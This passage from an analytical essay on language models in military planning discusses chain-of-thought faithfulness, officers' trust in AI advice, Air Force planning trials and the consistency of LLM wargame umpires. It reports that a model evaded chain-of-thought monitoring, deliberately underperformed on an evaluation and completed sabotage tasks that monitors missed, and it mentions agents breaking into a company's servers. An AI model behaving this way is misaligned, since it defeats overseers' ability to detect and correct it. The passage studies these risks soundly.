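The lowest rate is somewhat uncertain because the claim about an earlier conversation changed only about 11 per cent of the answers, and Young ran each version of a question once. A model sometimes changes its answer by chance, and if the new answer happened to match the hint, the test would count it as unacknowledged influence. Repeating each version many times, as the sceptical officer did, would separate chance changes from real effects.

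The rates also depend heavily on how the researcher decides what counts as acknowledgement. Young got 74.8 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice what Chen and colleagues had found. Young suggests that more explicit hints, an updated model and a broader definition of acknowledgement may explain the difference. A second method, which searched for keywords and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three language models, raised the overall rate from 69.7 to 82.6 per cent.

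The two methods' results were much further apart for the expert's opinion, at 53.9 and 97.3 per cent. The word search accepted any mention of the professor, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to judge whether the answer depended on the professor's opinion. Many chains of thought seem to mention the professor in passing and then give other grounds for the answer. A language model could easily mislead a commander in the same way, by giving a long tactical argument and adding at the end that the plan also fits his stated preference.

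Officers may not see the chain of thought. Young searched for words related to the hint and found them in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young takes this to mean that the models suppress what they have recognised. A simpler explanation is that the final answer to a multiple-choice question can be too short to include how the model reached it. Either way, officers who see only the final answer miss most of the evidence of what influenced it.

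Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* found unfaithful reasoning in prompts without them. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to contradictory questions. For instance, it might say yes when asked whether the north bridge is the better crossing and yes when asked whether the south bridge is, changing its criteria to justify each answer. Models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful, but not entirely faithful. Similarly, the forecasting models that Li and colleagues tested hardly ever mentioned the later events that had improved their forecasts.

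None of these tests used military plans. An unfaithful justification is probably easier to write for a plan than for a quiz question, because a quiz question has one right answer, while there may be good reasons to choose either of two bridges. A small cue can then determine which bridge the model chooses, and the model can support either choice with true statements.

The same problem affects research that treats models' stated reasons as data. Solopova and colleagues counted how often six models appealed to stability and de-escalation. Those counts measure how the models justified their choices, which may differ from what caused the choices. Kenneth Payne uses models' written reasoning as evidence of their strategy in simulated crises, which calls for the same caution.

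Language models therefore avoid the obstacle of a planner that gives no reasons. It is still hard to find out why a model chose a plan, and fluent reasons can make this problem harder to notice.

### Reasoning that became harder to monitor

Young's study covered openly available models from early 2026 or before. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that a newer and more capable model, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This gives less reason to expect that the problem will disappear as models improve. Monitorability is how well someone who reads a model's reasoning can detect what the model is doing. It differs from faithfulness because a chain of thought can be genuine at every step and still omit a fact that the monitor needs.

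OpenAI found that Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected, and it could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks that the company's internal monitors missed. OpenAI called the decrease in monitorability "substantial" in the model's technical documentation, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

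Most of these results come from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to hide something, which a planning staff wouldn't do. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides encoded reasoning in ordinary text, and infers that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor in a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks.

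That last figure is hard to interpret alongside the others because OpenAI's monitoring covers the chain of thought as well as the model's actions. If the flags relied partly on incriminating statements in the reasoning, a model that made fewer such statements would receive fewer flags even if it behaved no better. The tests based only on actions don't have this weakness.

A model's design may also affect how much its written steps reveal. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass the network's internal numbers through the same layers repeatedly before writing the next piece of text. This lets the model do more of its work before any words appear. Outside experts told Fortune they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might take the method further, until the written steps revealed nothing about how a model reached its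 answer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged the company behind Astra to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

An army that buys its planning model from such a company has little say in the model's design. Developers may choose designs for speed and capability, and a staff that had learned to check one model's chain of thought could find the next version's less informative. JEV-Star, the StarCraft II system that relied on Astra for its strategic plans, shows how quickly a new model can be built into a planning system.

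### Why partly faithful reasoning is still useful

A chain of thought can help a reviewer find errors even if it is incomplete. Baker and colleagues, whose argument Young summarises, distinguish between requiring the text to mirror the model's internal computation exactly and requiring only that it correlate with the behaviour a monitor is checking for. Von Arx, Deng and colleagues took a similar position in a 2025 post for METR, an organisation that tests AI models. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) lists the post as "CoT may be highly informative despite 'unfaithfulness'".

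OpenAI says that monitoring chains of thought has helped its researchers reduce misaligned behaviour in models, Gizmodo reports. OpenAI is assessing a method it uses itself, but its readiness to publish Astra's poor results makes the claim more credible. Gizmodo also notes that several OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, had argued in a 2025 paper that such monitoring was valuable but "fragile".

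The hint tests also support the argument for some kinds of problem. Young found that models acknowledged the stolen answer key in their reasoning in 79.4 per cent of the cases where it changed their answer. Young also cites Cornish and Rogers's study of 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. Reading the reasoning may therefore catch obvious misconduct but often miss influences that look innocent, such as a commander's preference.

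Reviewers can also check the claims in a justification even if it is unfaithful. If the model writes that the road to the north bridge can carry tanks, an engineer can check whether it can, regardless of whether the road influenced the recommendation. A false claim is a reason to distrust the plan. But the reviewer checks only what the model mentions, and could confirm every statement about the north bridge without learning that the south bridge was better.

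A model's written reasoning is probably most informative when the model needs it to reach its answer. Lanham and colleagues tested this in 2023 by cutting chains of thought short or inserting mistakes into them. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning* reports that models could often still reach the correct answer, which suggests they hadn't needed the text. But the effect varied widely between tasks, as Young notes. A model that works out how much fuel three battalions need over four days may depend on its written intermediate sums, so an error in them would probably make the result wrong. The same model can choose between two bridges without writing anything first. OpenAI's suggestion that Astra's evasion may be limited to tasks with little reasoning fits this pattern.

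Developers can put some of the reasoning into a form that has to be faithful. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a language model translates a question into a computer program and ordinary software then runs the program to get the answer. Because the program produces the answer, anyone who can read it can see where the answer came from. GenWar Sim gets part of this benefit by leaving combat to a simulator, and RAND's rule-based agents of the 1980s had all of it. The method works only for questions that can be written as a program, and it doesn't show why the model translated the question as it did.

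Another option is to set aside the model's own explanation and return to changing one input at a time. Deleting a fact from the prompt and running it again requires no access to the model's internals, and COA-GPT wrote its plans in seconds. Deleting each of 30 facts in turn and running every version 20 times would take 30 × 20 = 600 plans, which is feasible in an afternoon. The test can still miss an influence that appears in more than one place. If both the briefing notes and the mission statement include the commander's preference, deleting either one may change nothing. Testing every pair of facts would add 435 versions, or 8,700 plans. A staff could reasonably limit the test to the few inputs that ought to have no influence, starting with the commander's opinion.

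### What officers do with machine advice

Many critics of military AI fear automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. A persuasive justification would make this worse if officers already tended to approve whatever appeared on the screen. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is a reluctance to accept a machine's advice even when it's good. Experiments so far have had mixed results.

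The largest of them is *Black Box Warfare* (Journal of Conflict Resolution, 2026). The researchers built a close replica of an AI system that recommends military targets and ran two experiments with a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Explanations reduced the aversion and led participants to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully.

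*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) appears to describe the same research. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI system, but this difference disappeared when the information was more detailed. Shereshevsky and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias, though he stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

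If an explanation is accurate, it helps officers overcome an unjustified prejudice against useful advice. But an explanation that is only plausible could also make them more willing to accept advice, and their willingness to approve a strike doesn't show that they were right to approve it. A test of whether explanations help would have to include bad recommendations and count how many the officers rejected.

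*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) did include bad advice. In May 2025, 236 West Point cadets had seven or ten seconds to identify each aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, either right or wrong, from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 university-educated young people from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022.

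When the AI gave wrong advice in the easier rounds, the cadets had an estimated 8.3 per cent chance of switching to the wrong answer, compared with 18.2 per cent for the public. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser had supposedly been extensively tested and trained, but in only 4.6 per cent when it was supposedly still being tested. Whether the adviser was human or a machine made almost no difference to them.

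Kahn and colleagues think that military education and training with AI may explain the cadets' better results. But the cadets were also better at the task. In practice, they answered 77 per cent correctly, while the public answered 52 per cent correctly, hardly better than guessing, and so had good reason to take advice. The estimates adjust for practice scores, age and sex, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of training.

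The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which probably overstates their aversion to it. The cadets had five easier rounds each, or 1,180 in total. An AI system gave the advice in about 44 per cent of all rounds, so roughly 520 of the easier ones would have had AI advice. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. Cadets who were already right had no reason to change their answer after correct advice, but the measure would count keeping it as a rejection.

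Other work suggests that service members don't simply defer to machines. An article from the Australian Army Research Centre describes realistic simulations of decisions about lethal force, in which researchers observed participants' behavior instead of asking for their opinions. It concludes that people may not always take a decision aid's output into account. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about AI in strategic decisions. They trusted it more when it served non-lethal purposes, was precise, left some control to people and operated under international oversight. The survey measured attitudes, however, and officers who are cautious in their answers may behave differently during a long night at headquarters.

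The cadets' low error rate in identifying aircraft is hard to apply to planning. In the easier rounds, a cadet could compare the picture with a guide and see that the advice was wrong, and the advice came without a written argument. An officer with a language model's plan has no such guide and gets several paragraphs of persuasive reasons for accepting it. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, discusses COA-GPT as a case and warns against relying too much on a system whose workings are opaque. The cadet experiments tested simpler advice, so they neither confirm nor dispel that worry.

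An article in War on the Rocks suggests that a commander who accepts only familiar reasoning would reject some of the best AI plans, because the most creative ones will also be the hardest to understand. It compares them with Ulysses Grant's plan to take Vicksburg in the American Civil War. Grant's subordinate William Sherman thought the plan unsound but followed orders, and it worked. However, one success is weak evidence that baffling plans often work, because writers are less likely to cite the ones that failed. Sherman also had reason to trust Grant, having served under him at Shiloh. A staff can build up similar experience of a language model by recording how its advice turns out, but must start again whenever the developer replaces the model.

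The volume of advice limits how closely anyone can examine it. Shereshevsky compares a human team that identifies 100 lawful targets in a year with an AI system that produces 50 in a day. He worries that armed forces will attack far more of what the law permits, but that pace would also leave less time to check each explanation. An officer with one recommendation to review can question the reasons, check the facts and have the staff run the prompt again without the commander's remark, but an officer with 50 to review before midnight will probably read the justification and decide whether it sounds right.

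## Can anyone check whether its judgment is right?

An officer who has read a model's reasons for a plan still has to decide whether the plan is good. Even a faithful explanation would show only why the model chose the plan, and a model's real reasons can lead it to choose a bad one.

Staff can check part of any plan against records. Suppose a language model proposes that four aircraft destroy an enemy radar before dawn. A planner can look up how far the aircraft fly on the fuel they carry, how far away the radar is, and whether the weapons work through the forecast cloud. These questions of feasibility have a ground truth, an independent record of the right answer, because people have flown the aircraft and tested the weapons.

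Whether the attack is wise depends on how the enemy would respond and what else the four aircraft could have done that morning. If the commander sends them, he sees one result and never learns what would have happened if he had kept them back. He can infer little from that result about whether he decided well, because an attack that fails three times in ten may still be well worth making. So there is no ground truth for checking whether a plan is sound.

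### Why one battle can't validate a combat model

Analysts faced this problem long before language models, because combat models also predict what an attack would achieve. They validate such a model by comparing its results with real combat, but this helps less than one might expect, even when the model is very simple.

Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, published two of the simplest during the First World War. Let Blue start a battle with *B*₀ soldiers and finish with *B*, and let Red start with *R*₀ and finish with *R*. The numbers β and ρ measure how effective each Blue and each Red soldier is. For soldiers who aim at individual enemies, Lanchester's square law gives

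β(*B*₀² − *B*²) = ρ(*R*₀² − *R*²).

For soldiers who fire into an area without a particular target, his linear law gives

β(*B*₀ − *B*) = ρ(*R*₀ − *R*).

In an invented battle between 100 Blue and 100 Red soldiers, Blue loses 20 and Red loses 40. The square law matches these losses exactly if a Blue soldier is about 1.78 times as effective as a Red one, and the linear law matches them exactly if a Blue soldier is twice as effective. If 100 Blue soldiers then fight 150 Red soldiers to the end, Red wins under the square law, because 1.78 × 100² is 17,800 and 150² is 22,500, but Blue wins under the linear law, because 2 × 100 is 200, which is more than 150.

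An analyst who has only the first battle's total losses can't tell which law to trust. Daily loss figures would help, and so would data from more battles. But battles differ in terrain, weapons and commanders, and a modern simulator contains far more estimated numbers than these two laws do.

A language model that predicts the result of an attack has the same weakness, because it learned from accounts of battles that each happened once. A critic can find and dispute the ratio of 1.78 because the simulator's designers wrote it down, but a language model contains no such entry, so the critic can dispute only its prediction. Unlike reinforcement learning, learning from text doesn't require a trustworthy score for every outcome, but the obstacle remains because a staff still needs such a score to tell good plans from bad.

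### The Air Force's planning trials

Feasibility is better suited to experiments, and the US Air Force ran three in 2025. The series, called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), compared military staff with planning software from several developers. The Air Force claimed that in DASH-1 the software made planning seven times faster without adding mistakes.

In DASH-2, the software had to choose aircraft and weapons for a set of targets. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that staff took about 16 minutes to produce three courses of action, while the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds (Breaking Defense, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025). Some of the software's plans wouldn't have worked. For example, Claude said it proposed using infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Air Force Grapples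 with Limitations of AI*). He called the errors subtle and noted that the developers had only had two weeks.

*Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* (Henley), the Air Force's own account, is more favourable. It reports that the software was as accurate as the human teams, and that a single adjustment would have raised one tool's share of valid recommendations from 70 to more than 90 per cent. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 30 per cent of those were invalid, somebody would have to find 90 bad plans for each problem. Ordinary software can find some of them, because a rule against using infrared weapons in cloud takes only a few lines of code. But somebody has to think of each rule first, and errors that no rule covers will still reach an officer.

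DASH-3, in September 2025, used harder problems, such as rerouting aircraft whose base had been damaged or protecting a Navy vessel adrift without power. Operators from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom took part. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the best tool's plans were 97 per cent "viable and tactically valid", against 48 per cent for the human teams, who typically took about 19 minutes. The 97 per cent figure is for one tool among seven teams' entries, so this compares the best machine with typical people. Henley gives no figures for the other tools or the best human team.

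It isn't clear who decided which plans were valid. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* attributes the evaluation to the Air Force, but neither Breaking Defense nor Henley names the scorers, gives their criteria or says whether they knew which plans came from software. The scorers' identity is important because "tactically valid" sounds partly like a matter of opinion.

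They also don't specify which of the tools, if any, were language models. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, said his team saw no hallucinations (invented facts) and warned about them particularly in language models, so some of the tools probably used one. The thousands of solutions an hour in DASH-2 look more like the output of conventional search software. The trials are therefore weak evidence about language models, though they show that machines can write feasible plans quickly.

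Ohlund gave several reasons not to read too much into the human score. The organisers deliberately took the operators outside their normal training, put them under time pressure and gave them unclassified stand-ins for the data they usually work with. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing material, which the operators often forgot or misremembered. The company behind the best tool had reformatted all the data and translated the narrative passages so its software could use them.

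The best-known error in DASH-2 came from weather, which DASH-3 did not fully simulate. People announced its effects instead, such as an airfield closure. The software may therefore have had fewer chances to repeat the mistake, so the 97 per cent doesn't show that the developers had fixed it.

With those reservations, the DASH results are encouraging for narrow tasks. Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, argued at the same conference as General Claude that in such tasks officers can still tell roughly what the answer should look like, and so can notice a bad one. The obstacle to getting feasible plans has moved from training to review. The developer no longer needs to turn every limit into a reward, but the staff needs a complete, current list of limits to check each plan against. A plan that passes every check can still be a bad idea, for example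 if it protects the drifting ship by leaving an airbase undefended.

### Umpires with and without rules

In a wargame, somebody has to decide what each move achieved before the next turn can start, even when there is no ground truth to check the decision against. In the 1820s, umpires of the Prussian army's Kriegsspiel settled combat with tables and dice. By the 1870s, many were using their own judgment instead because the rules were too slow. Some officers then complained that nobody present knew how to umpire properly.

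Wargamers now distinguish three methods of adjudication. In *rigid* adjudication, fixed rules or data determine the result. In *free* adjudication, the umpire decides from professional experience. In *semi-rigid* adjudication, the umpire may change the result given by the rules. GenWar Sim is close to rigid because it leaves combat to a simulator. The language-model umpire in Hogan and Brennen's Snow Globe uses free adjudication.

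The US Army War College combined human and machine judgment in a three-day classroom game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, described in War Room. Instructors gave a commercial language model both teams' written plans and course material. The model identified where the plans collided and recommended an outcome. Nobody had told it which criteria to use, and it used three: the balance of risk and decisiveness, how well a plan combined different kinds of forces, and its use of allies. The instructors found these close to their curriculum, which is reassuring for classroom use but doesn't show that the criteria decide wars.

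The instructors decided the large battles themselves, and the model then estimated the losses. In one turn, it reported that a landing force had lost about 70 per cent of two amphibious brigades. War Room mentions no combat calculation behind this figure. The instructors also had to edit out occasional hallucinations and adjust some results to suit the lesson.

On 12 November 2025, the Army's Command and General Staff College ran a game closer to the semi-rigid method. According to *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College*, a Small Wars Journal article by the exercise's instructors and students, the model had tables giving a missile's chance of destroying its target, from 10 to 38 per cent. Two groups of 16 officers spent 60 to 90 seconds checking each of its rulings and corrected it when it underestimated enemy missiles. They completed nine turns in under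 three hours, while groups without the model completed at most two.

In the sixth turn, the model identified a fuel shortage at a base that the officers had missed. This was a feasibility problem, which the officers could confirm by adding up the fuel. When they corrected the missile losses, they replaced the model's estimate with their own. Theirs may well be better, but they couldn't confirm it because they, like the model, had no record of such a battle.

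The article treats the nine turns as equivalent to 900 because each included hundreds of random repetitions. Like Chretien's thousand runs of his supply wargame, these repetitions can't show whether the numbers in the tables are right.

NATO is also interested in machine umpires. *From Strategy to Code*, from its Joint Warfare Centre, describes a pilot wargame that tested language models at adjudicating rules, advising players, running a side and writing scenarios. Experts can judge how well a scenario is written by reading it. In *Effective and responsible use of large language models in strategic wargaming* (2026), Meerveld and colleagues asked wargaming experts to compare texts by people and by a language model, and the model's were as good or better wherever a comparison was possible. But experts can't tell from a well-written battle report whether the battle would have gone that way.

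### The same action, the same dice, a second ruling

Without a ground truth, researchers can still measure whether an umpire gives the same ruling twice. Epstein (2026) did this with two language models in *Thumb on the scale*. His preprint has not been peer reviewed, and he runs a consultancy that designs wargames and could profit from the methods he tests. The exercise concerned the aftermath of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Although this isn't a military scenario, the task of ruling on a proposed action is much the same.

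Each turn of the game works as follows:

1. A player, whose moves follow a fixed script, proposes an action, states its chance of success and lists points for and against it.
2. The umpire sets a difficulty from 1 to 20 and a modifier, a bonus or penalty for the quality of the case.
3. The software rolls a 20-sided die, and the action succeeds if the roll plus the modifier reaches the difficulty.

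For a stated chance of *c* per cent, the game's rulebook sets the difficulty at

(100 − *c*) / 5 + 1,

rounded to a whole number. In one example, a player claims a 60 per cent chance, so the difficulty is 9. The modifier is 2 and the die shows 10, which makes 12, and the action succeeds. Gemini 3.1 Pro, ruling freely on the same action, sets the difficulty at 12 with no modifier. The same roll of 10 now fails.

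Epstein took 378 actions from nine games, kept every die roll fixed and had the models rule on them again. In the semi-rigid version, the model started from the rulebook's difficulty and could adjust it if it gave a reason. In the free version, it set the difficulty itself. About six weeks later he repeated the rulings and counted how many outcomes had changed:

| Language model as umpire | Semi-rigid: outcomes changed on repeat (%) | Free: outcomes changed on repeat (%) |
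|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.9 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1 | 13.5 |

Replacing one model with the other changed about 3 percentage points more of the rulings than these repeat runs did, and nine games are too few to confirm that difference. For an organiser who wants steady rulings, whether the model has a rulebook to start from therefore matters more than which model it is. The models weren't simply copying the rulebook. Claude Opus 5 was the steadier of the two, even though it kept the rulebook's difficulty in only 16.4 per cent of semi-rigid rulings, compared with 92.9 per cent for Gemini. Updates to the models during the six weeks may have caused some of the changes.

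An umpire can be consistent and still be wrong. Epstein's rulebook, for example, gives the same ruling every time, but it uses whatever chance of success the player claims, so it rewards exaggeration. With no modifier, a player who claims 60 per cent succeeds on 12 of the die's 20 faces, and one who claims 90 per cent for the same action succeeds on 18.

Epstein also tried a panel of four models and took the median of their estimates. The panel reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 results, but successes rose only from 271 to 279, because 24 failures became successes and 16 successes became failures. An analyst who compared only the success rates would have seen almost no difference.

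The panel's members didn't help to identify doubtful rulings either. They could answer "not sure", but none did in 1,511 individual rulings. Epstein had expected the rulings that most divided the panel to be the most likely to differ from the rulebook's, but the correlation was 0.02. A commentary in War on the Rocks similarly complains that language models in wargames give wrong answers as confidently as right ones.

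### What fifteen rulings can support

A changed ruling matters most if a conclusion depends on it. Epstein traced each of the exercise's four published findings back to the rulings that could affect it. The last column of the table below covers the six language-model set-ups he tried and his repeat runs.

| Finding | Rulings behind it | Games with this result, as published | Games with this result, other umpires |
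|---|---|---|---|
| The players adopt a condition on releasing future agents | 190 | 9 of 9 | 8 to 9 |
| The lab lets outsiders investigate more of the incident | 76 | 3 of 9 | 2 to 3 |
| A new generation of agents resumes the old one's work | 15 | 6 of 9 | 6 to 9 |
| The investigators name a weakness in their evidence | 11 | 8 of 9 | 7 to 8 |

The finding about a new generation of agents was the least secure. Its count changed every time Epstein repeated a model's rulings, sometimes up and sometimes down. A simple calculation shows why this isn't surprising. If each of 15 rulings has a probability *p* of changing on a second run, independently of the others, the probability that at least one changes is

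1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁵.

If an umpire changes 5 per cent of its rulings, roughly the semi-rigid rate, the probability is 54 per cent. At 15 per cent, roughly the free rate, it is 91 per cent. An umpire would have to change fewer than about 0.7 per cent of its rulings to bring the probability below 10 per cent, and neither model came close to that.

The calculation assumes that rulings change independently, which isn't quite right. The same proposals recur from game to game, and each model saw its own earlier rulings, so changes may come in clusters. A changed ruling also doesn't always change the finding, since another action in the same game may produce the same event. The calculation therefore gives the chance that at least one ruling behind the conclusion changes, which is higher than the chance that the conclusion is overturned.

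Epstein advises organisers to count the rulings behind a conclusion before arguing about the umpire's quality. This is sensible and easy, but the number of rulings isn't all that matters. The finding with only 11 rulings behind it never changed by more than one game. How close each die roll came to the required number must matter too, because a proposal that rolled a 19 will succeed despite almost any change in difficulty.

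An organiser could also run the umpire three times and take the majority. How much this helps depends on how the disagreement is spread across actions. If every ruling is equally unsteady, a disagreement rate of 15 per cent falls to about 4 per cent. If the rulings are steady for 70 per cent of actions and a coin toss for the rest, the rate stays at 15 per cent, because the majority of three coin tosses is still a coin toss. But people could then use the repeats to identify those actions and decide them themselves.

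### The same crisis, asked again

Language models that advise players also change their answers. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, gave five models of that time the Taiwan Strait crisis from *Human vs. Machine* and let them answer in their own words. They collected 20 answers to the same prompt and compared all 190 possible pairs. For each pair they used BERTScore, a measure of how similar two texts are that treats synonyms as near matches, and defined the inconsistency as

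1 − BERTScore.

The researchers first altered ordinary texts in known ways to find out what the numbers meant. Replacing words with synonyms gave an average of 0.08, rearranging sentences gave 0.17, and changing the meaning gave 0.37. They took 0.25 or more as a sign that the meaning differed at least somewhat. All five models' answers to the crisis differed by more than rewording could explain.

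One pair of GPT-4 answers scored 0.73. The first answer recommended withdrawing a damaged destroyer for repairs and sending no more troops for now. The second recommended a hotline to China, $200 million for automated ship defences and permission to use flares and sound cannons. The two answers differ a great deal, but a president could follow both, so the score, which measures how different two pieces of advice are, does not always show how much they conflict.

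The usual remedy for varying answers is to lower the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses among likely next words. Shrivastava and colleagues found that this helped, but answers still varied noticeably at 0.2. At zero, a model should give nearly the same answer to the same prompt every time, but the answers varied again when the researchers reworded the prompt without changing its meaning. Two staff officers rarely phrase a question the same way, so a model set to zero can look steadier in testing than it will be in use.

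Lowering the temperature to make results more repeatable may also change what the model recommends. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), simulated nations reached an average escalation score of 11.1 after 14 days at a temperature of 1.0, and 6.7 at 0.01. The experiment provides no way to tell which level of escalation is more realistic.

Those experiments used older models, but newer ones have the same problem. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Experts wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, and the researchers varied these to make 9,514 prompts. Each model answered every prompt five times. In the crisis scenarios, the models chose among no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons.

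All five answers were the same for only 43 per cent of the crisis prompts. This is less inconsistent than it sounds, because a model that gives its most common answer 85 per cent of the time will give it five times in a row only about 44 per cent of the time. More worryingly, for 24 per cent of the prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Military staff who asked once would have seen only one of these recommendations. The researchers shuffled the options before each run, so the order may have contributed to the differences, but in the crisis scenarios no position was chosen much more often than the others.

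Gemini was the most consistent model in the crises, and its five answers agreed for 72 per cent of the prompts. It also chose to use nuclear weapons most often, though in only 1.9 per cent of its answers. Jensen and colleagues warn that stable answers "are not inherently safe". They had no correct answers to compare the choices with, and they didn't ask human experts the same questions.

### Human umpires vary too

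Supporters of machine umpires can fairly object that people are inconsistent too. An instructor may rule differently from one day to the next, and two retired colonels may disagree about the same landing. Epstein, Shrivastava and Jensen measured no human umpires or advisers, so their percentages can't show that language models are less consistent than people. In the student crises, Solopova and colleagues found that the severity of Qwen's and Grok's choices varied more across scenarios than that of the human players, who fell in the middle of the range. But the scenarios were different crises, and responding to them differently may be good judgment.

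A fair comparison would give experienced umpires and language models the same actions, information and dice. Both would rule on each action twice, some weeks apart and in a new order, so that people couldn't easily remember their first rulings. The umpires would not see one another's rulings. The researchers could then compare how often an umpire's two rulings differ, how often two umpires disagree, and how often a model disagrees with either. If experts also changed 15 per cent of their rulings, a model allowed to rule freely would be no less consistent than the people it replaced.

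Epstein plans a smaller version, in which two wargamers will rule on 40 of his actions without seeing the models' rulings. Forty may be too few. If a wargamer disagreed with a model on six of them, or 15 per cent, the true rate could plausibly be between about 7 and 29 per cent. The audit would show which rulings the two experts agree with, though Epstein calls it the only test of which rulings are right. Knowing what the experts agree with is useful because organisers trust such experts now, but both may make the same mistake.

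Language models are easier to test for consistency than human umpires. An organiser can have a model rule on all 378 actions again overnight, while human umpires are busy and remember what they decided. So a game with a machine umpire can come with a measurement of how much the rulings vary when repeated, which games with human umpires rarely have. That measurement doesn't show whether the rulings are right.

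To test a language model's judgment, researchers need events with recorded outcomes that the model can't have read about. Armed forces could get some of these from their own exercises. At training grounds such as Fort Irwin, soldiers fight with lasers instead of bullets, and instruments record who hit whom. Human umpires and language models could predict the result of each engagement from the two sides' plans before seeing the recording. This would test predictions about ambushes and river crossings between well-equipped units, which a combat model or rulebook could also be used to predict, but not about governments' decisions on escalation.

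## Can it cope with hidden information and a deceiving opponent?

A headquarters rarely knows exactly where the enemy is. Suppose a drone saw a tank company in a wood yesterday, and today the wood is empty. The company could be in any of several places, so the staff has to plan under fog of war. Later a platoon runs into the company and radios only "under fire, several vehicles". This is partial reporting, where little of what the staff's own troops see reaches headquarters. If yesterday's tanks were inflatable dummies, the enemy has deceived the staff.

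A planner can handle one of these problems and fail at the others. For example, it might estimate perfectly how far a tank company can drive overnight, but that estimate is useless if the company doesn't exist.

### How game-playing agents dealt with hidden forces

Goodman and colleagues explain that no program can track every possible hidden position in a large game, so programs usually sample from an estimate of what is hidden. A program might start with 1,000 guesses about where the tank company is and move the company in each guess as the enemy might move it. When a drone flies over a village and sees nothing, the program discards the guesses that put the company there and makes new ones from those that remain. It then looks for an order that works well across all the guesses.

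This method is known to undervalue scouting if the program works out the best plan separately for each guess about where the company is. Each plan then assumes the company's location is known, so sending a scout to find it would add nothing.

AlphaStar and the Dota 2 agent used networks with a memory of earlier observations instead of such a list. They learned through self-play what a partial view usually implied about what they could not see.

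Some games also involve deception. *Student of Games* lists earlier programs that used various combinations of search, learning and game theory to play poker, Scotland Yard (a chase after a hidden fugitive) and The Resistance (a party game with secret traitors). A poker player who raises with a weak hand sends a false signal, so a good poker program has to bluff and allow for bluffs. But it only has to interpret a few kinds of signal, because the rules limit players to folding, calling or raising.

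Most game-playing agents could not use language, so they rarely faced verbal deception. The board game Diplomacy depends on talk between players, but *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* reports that the strongest agents played a version without messages. The paper lets agents negotiate through a fixed protocol of binding contracts and also studies the risk of agents that misrepresent their plans.

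The software passed on everything that any friendly unit could see, so it did not model partial reporting. Goodman and colleagues noted in 2020 that computer-run wargames already had to model limits on the orders sent down to units, and they expected that wargames would later have to model limits on the reports sent back up.

Language models can read such reports as written, whereas the developer of a game-playing agent would have had to invent a numerical format for "under fire, several vehicles". A language model still has to identify what the report leaves out and request it. In *CivBench*, where models received only the information they requested, they lost games after failing to check how close their rivals were to winning.

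### Plans made with the enemy in full view

A good result in a simulated battle may be no evidence that a language model can cope with hidden information. COA-GPT is the clearest example, because its prompt gave the position of every enemy unit. The example record Goecks and Waytowich publish for a hostile unit has no entry for when anyone last saw it, who reported it or how sure they were.

The paper's introduction describes a future battlefield where communications are intermittent or fail, but the experiment gave COA-GPT a complete and correct picture. Its lead over the reinforcement-learning agents is therefore no evidence that it can plan with incomplete or incorrect information. Adding "seen six hours ago by one drone" to each record would be easy, but the experiment does not show how the plans would change.

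In *Large Language Models in Wargaming*, Chen and Chu (2024) hid the enemy's defences from a human player. The player had one aircraft with which to destroy a defended command building in Command: Modern Operations, the successor to CMANO. After each important change in the game, the researchers sent GPT-4 a screenshot and a description and asked for the next move.

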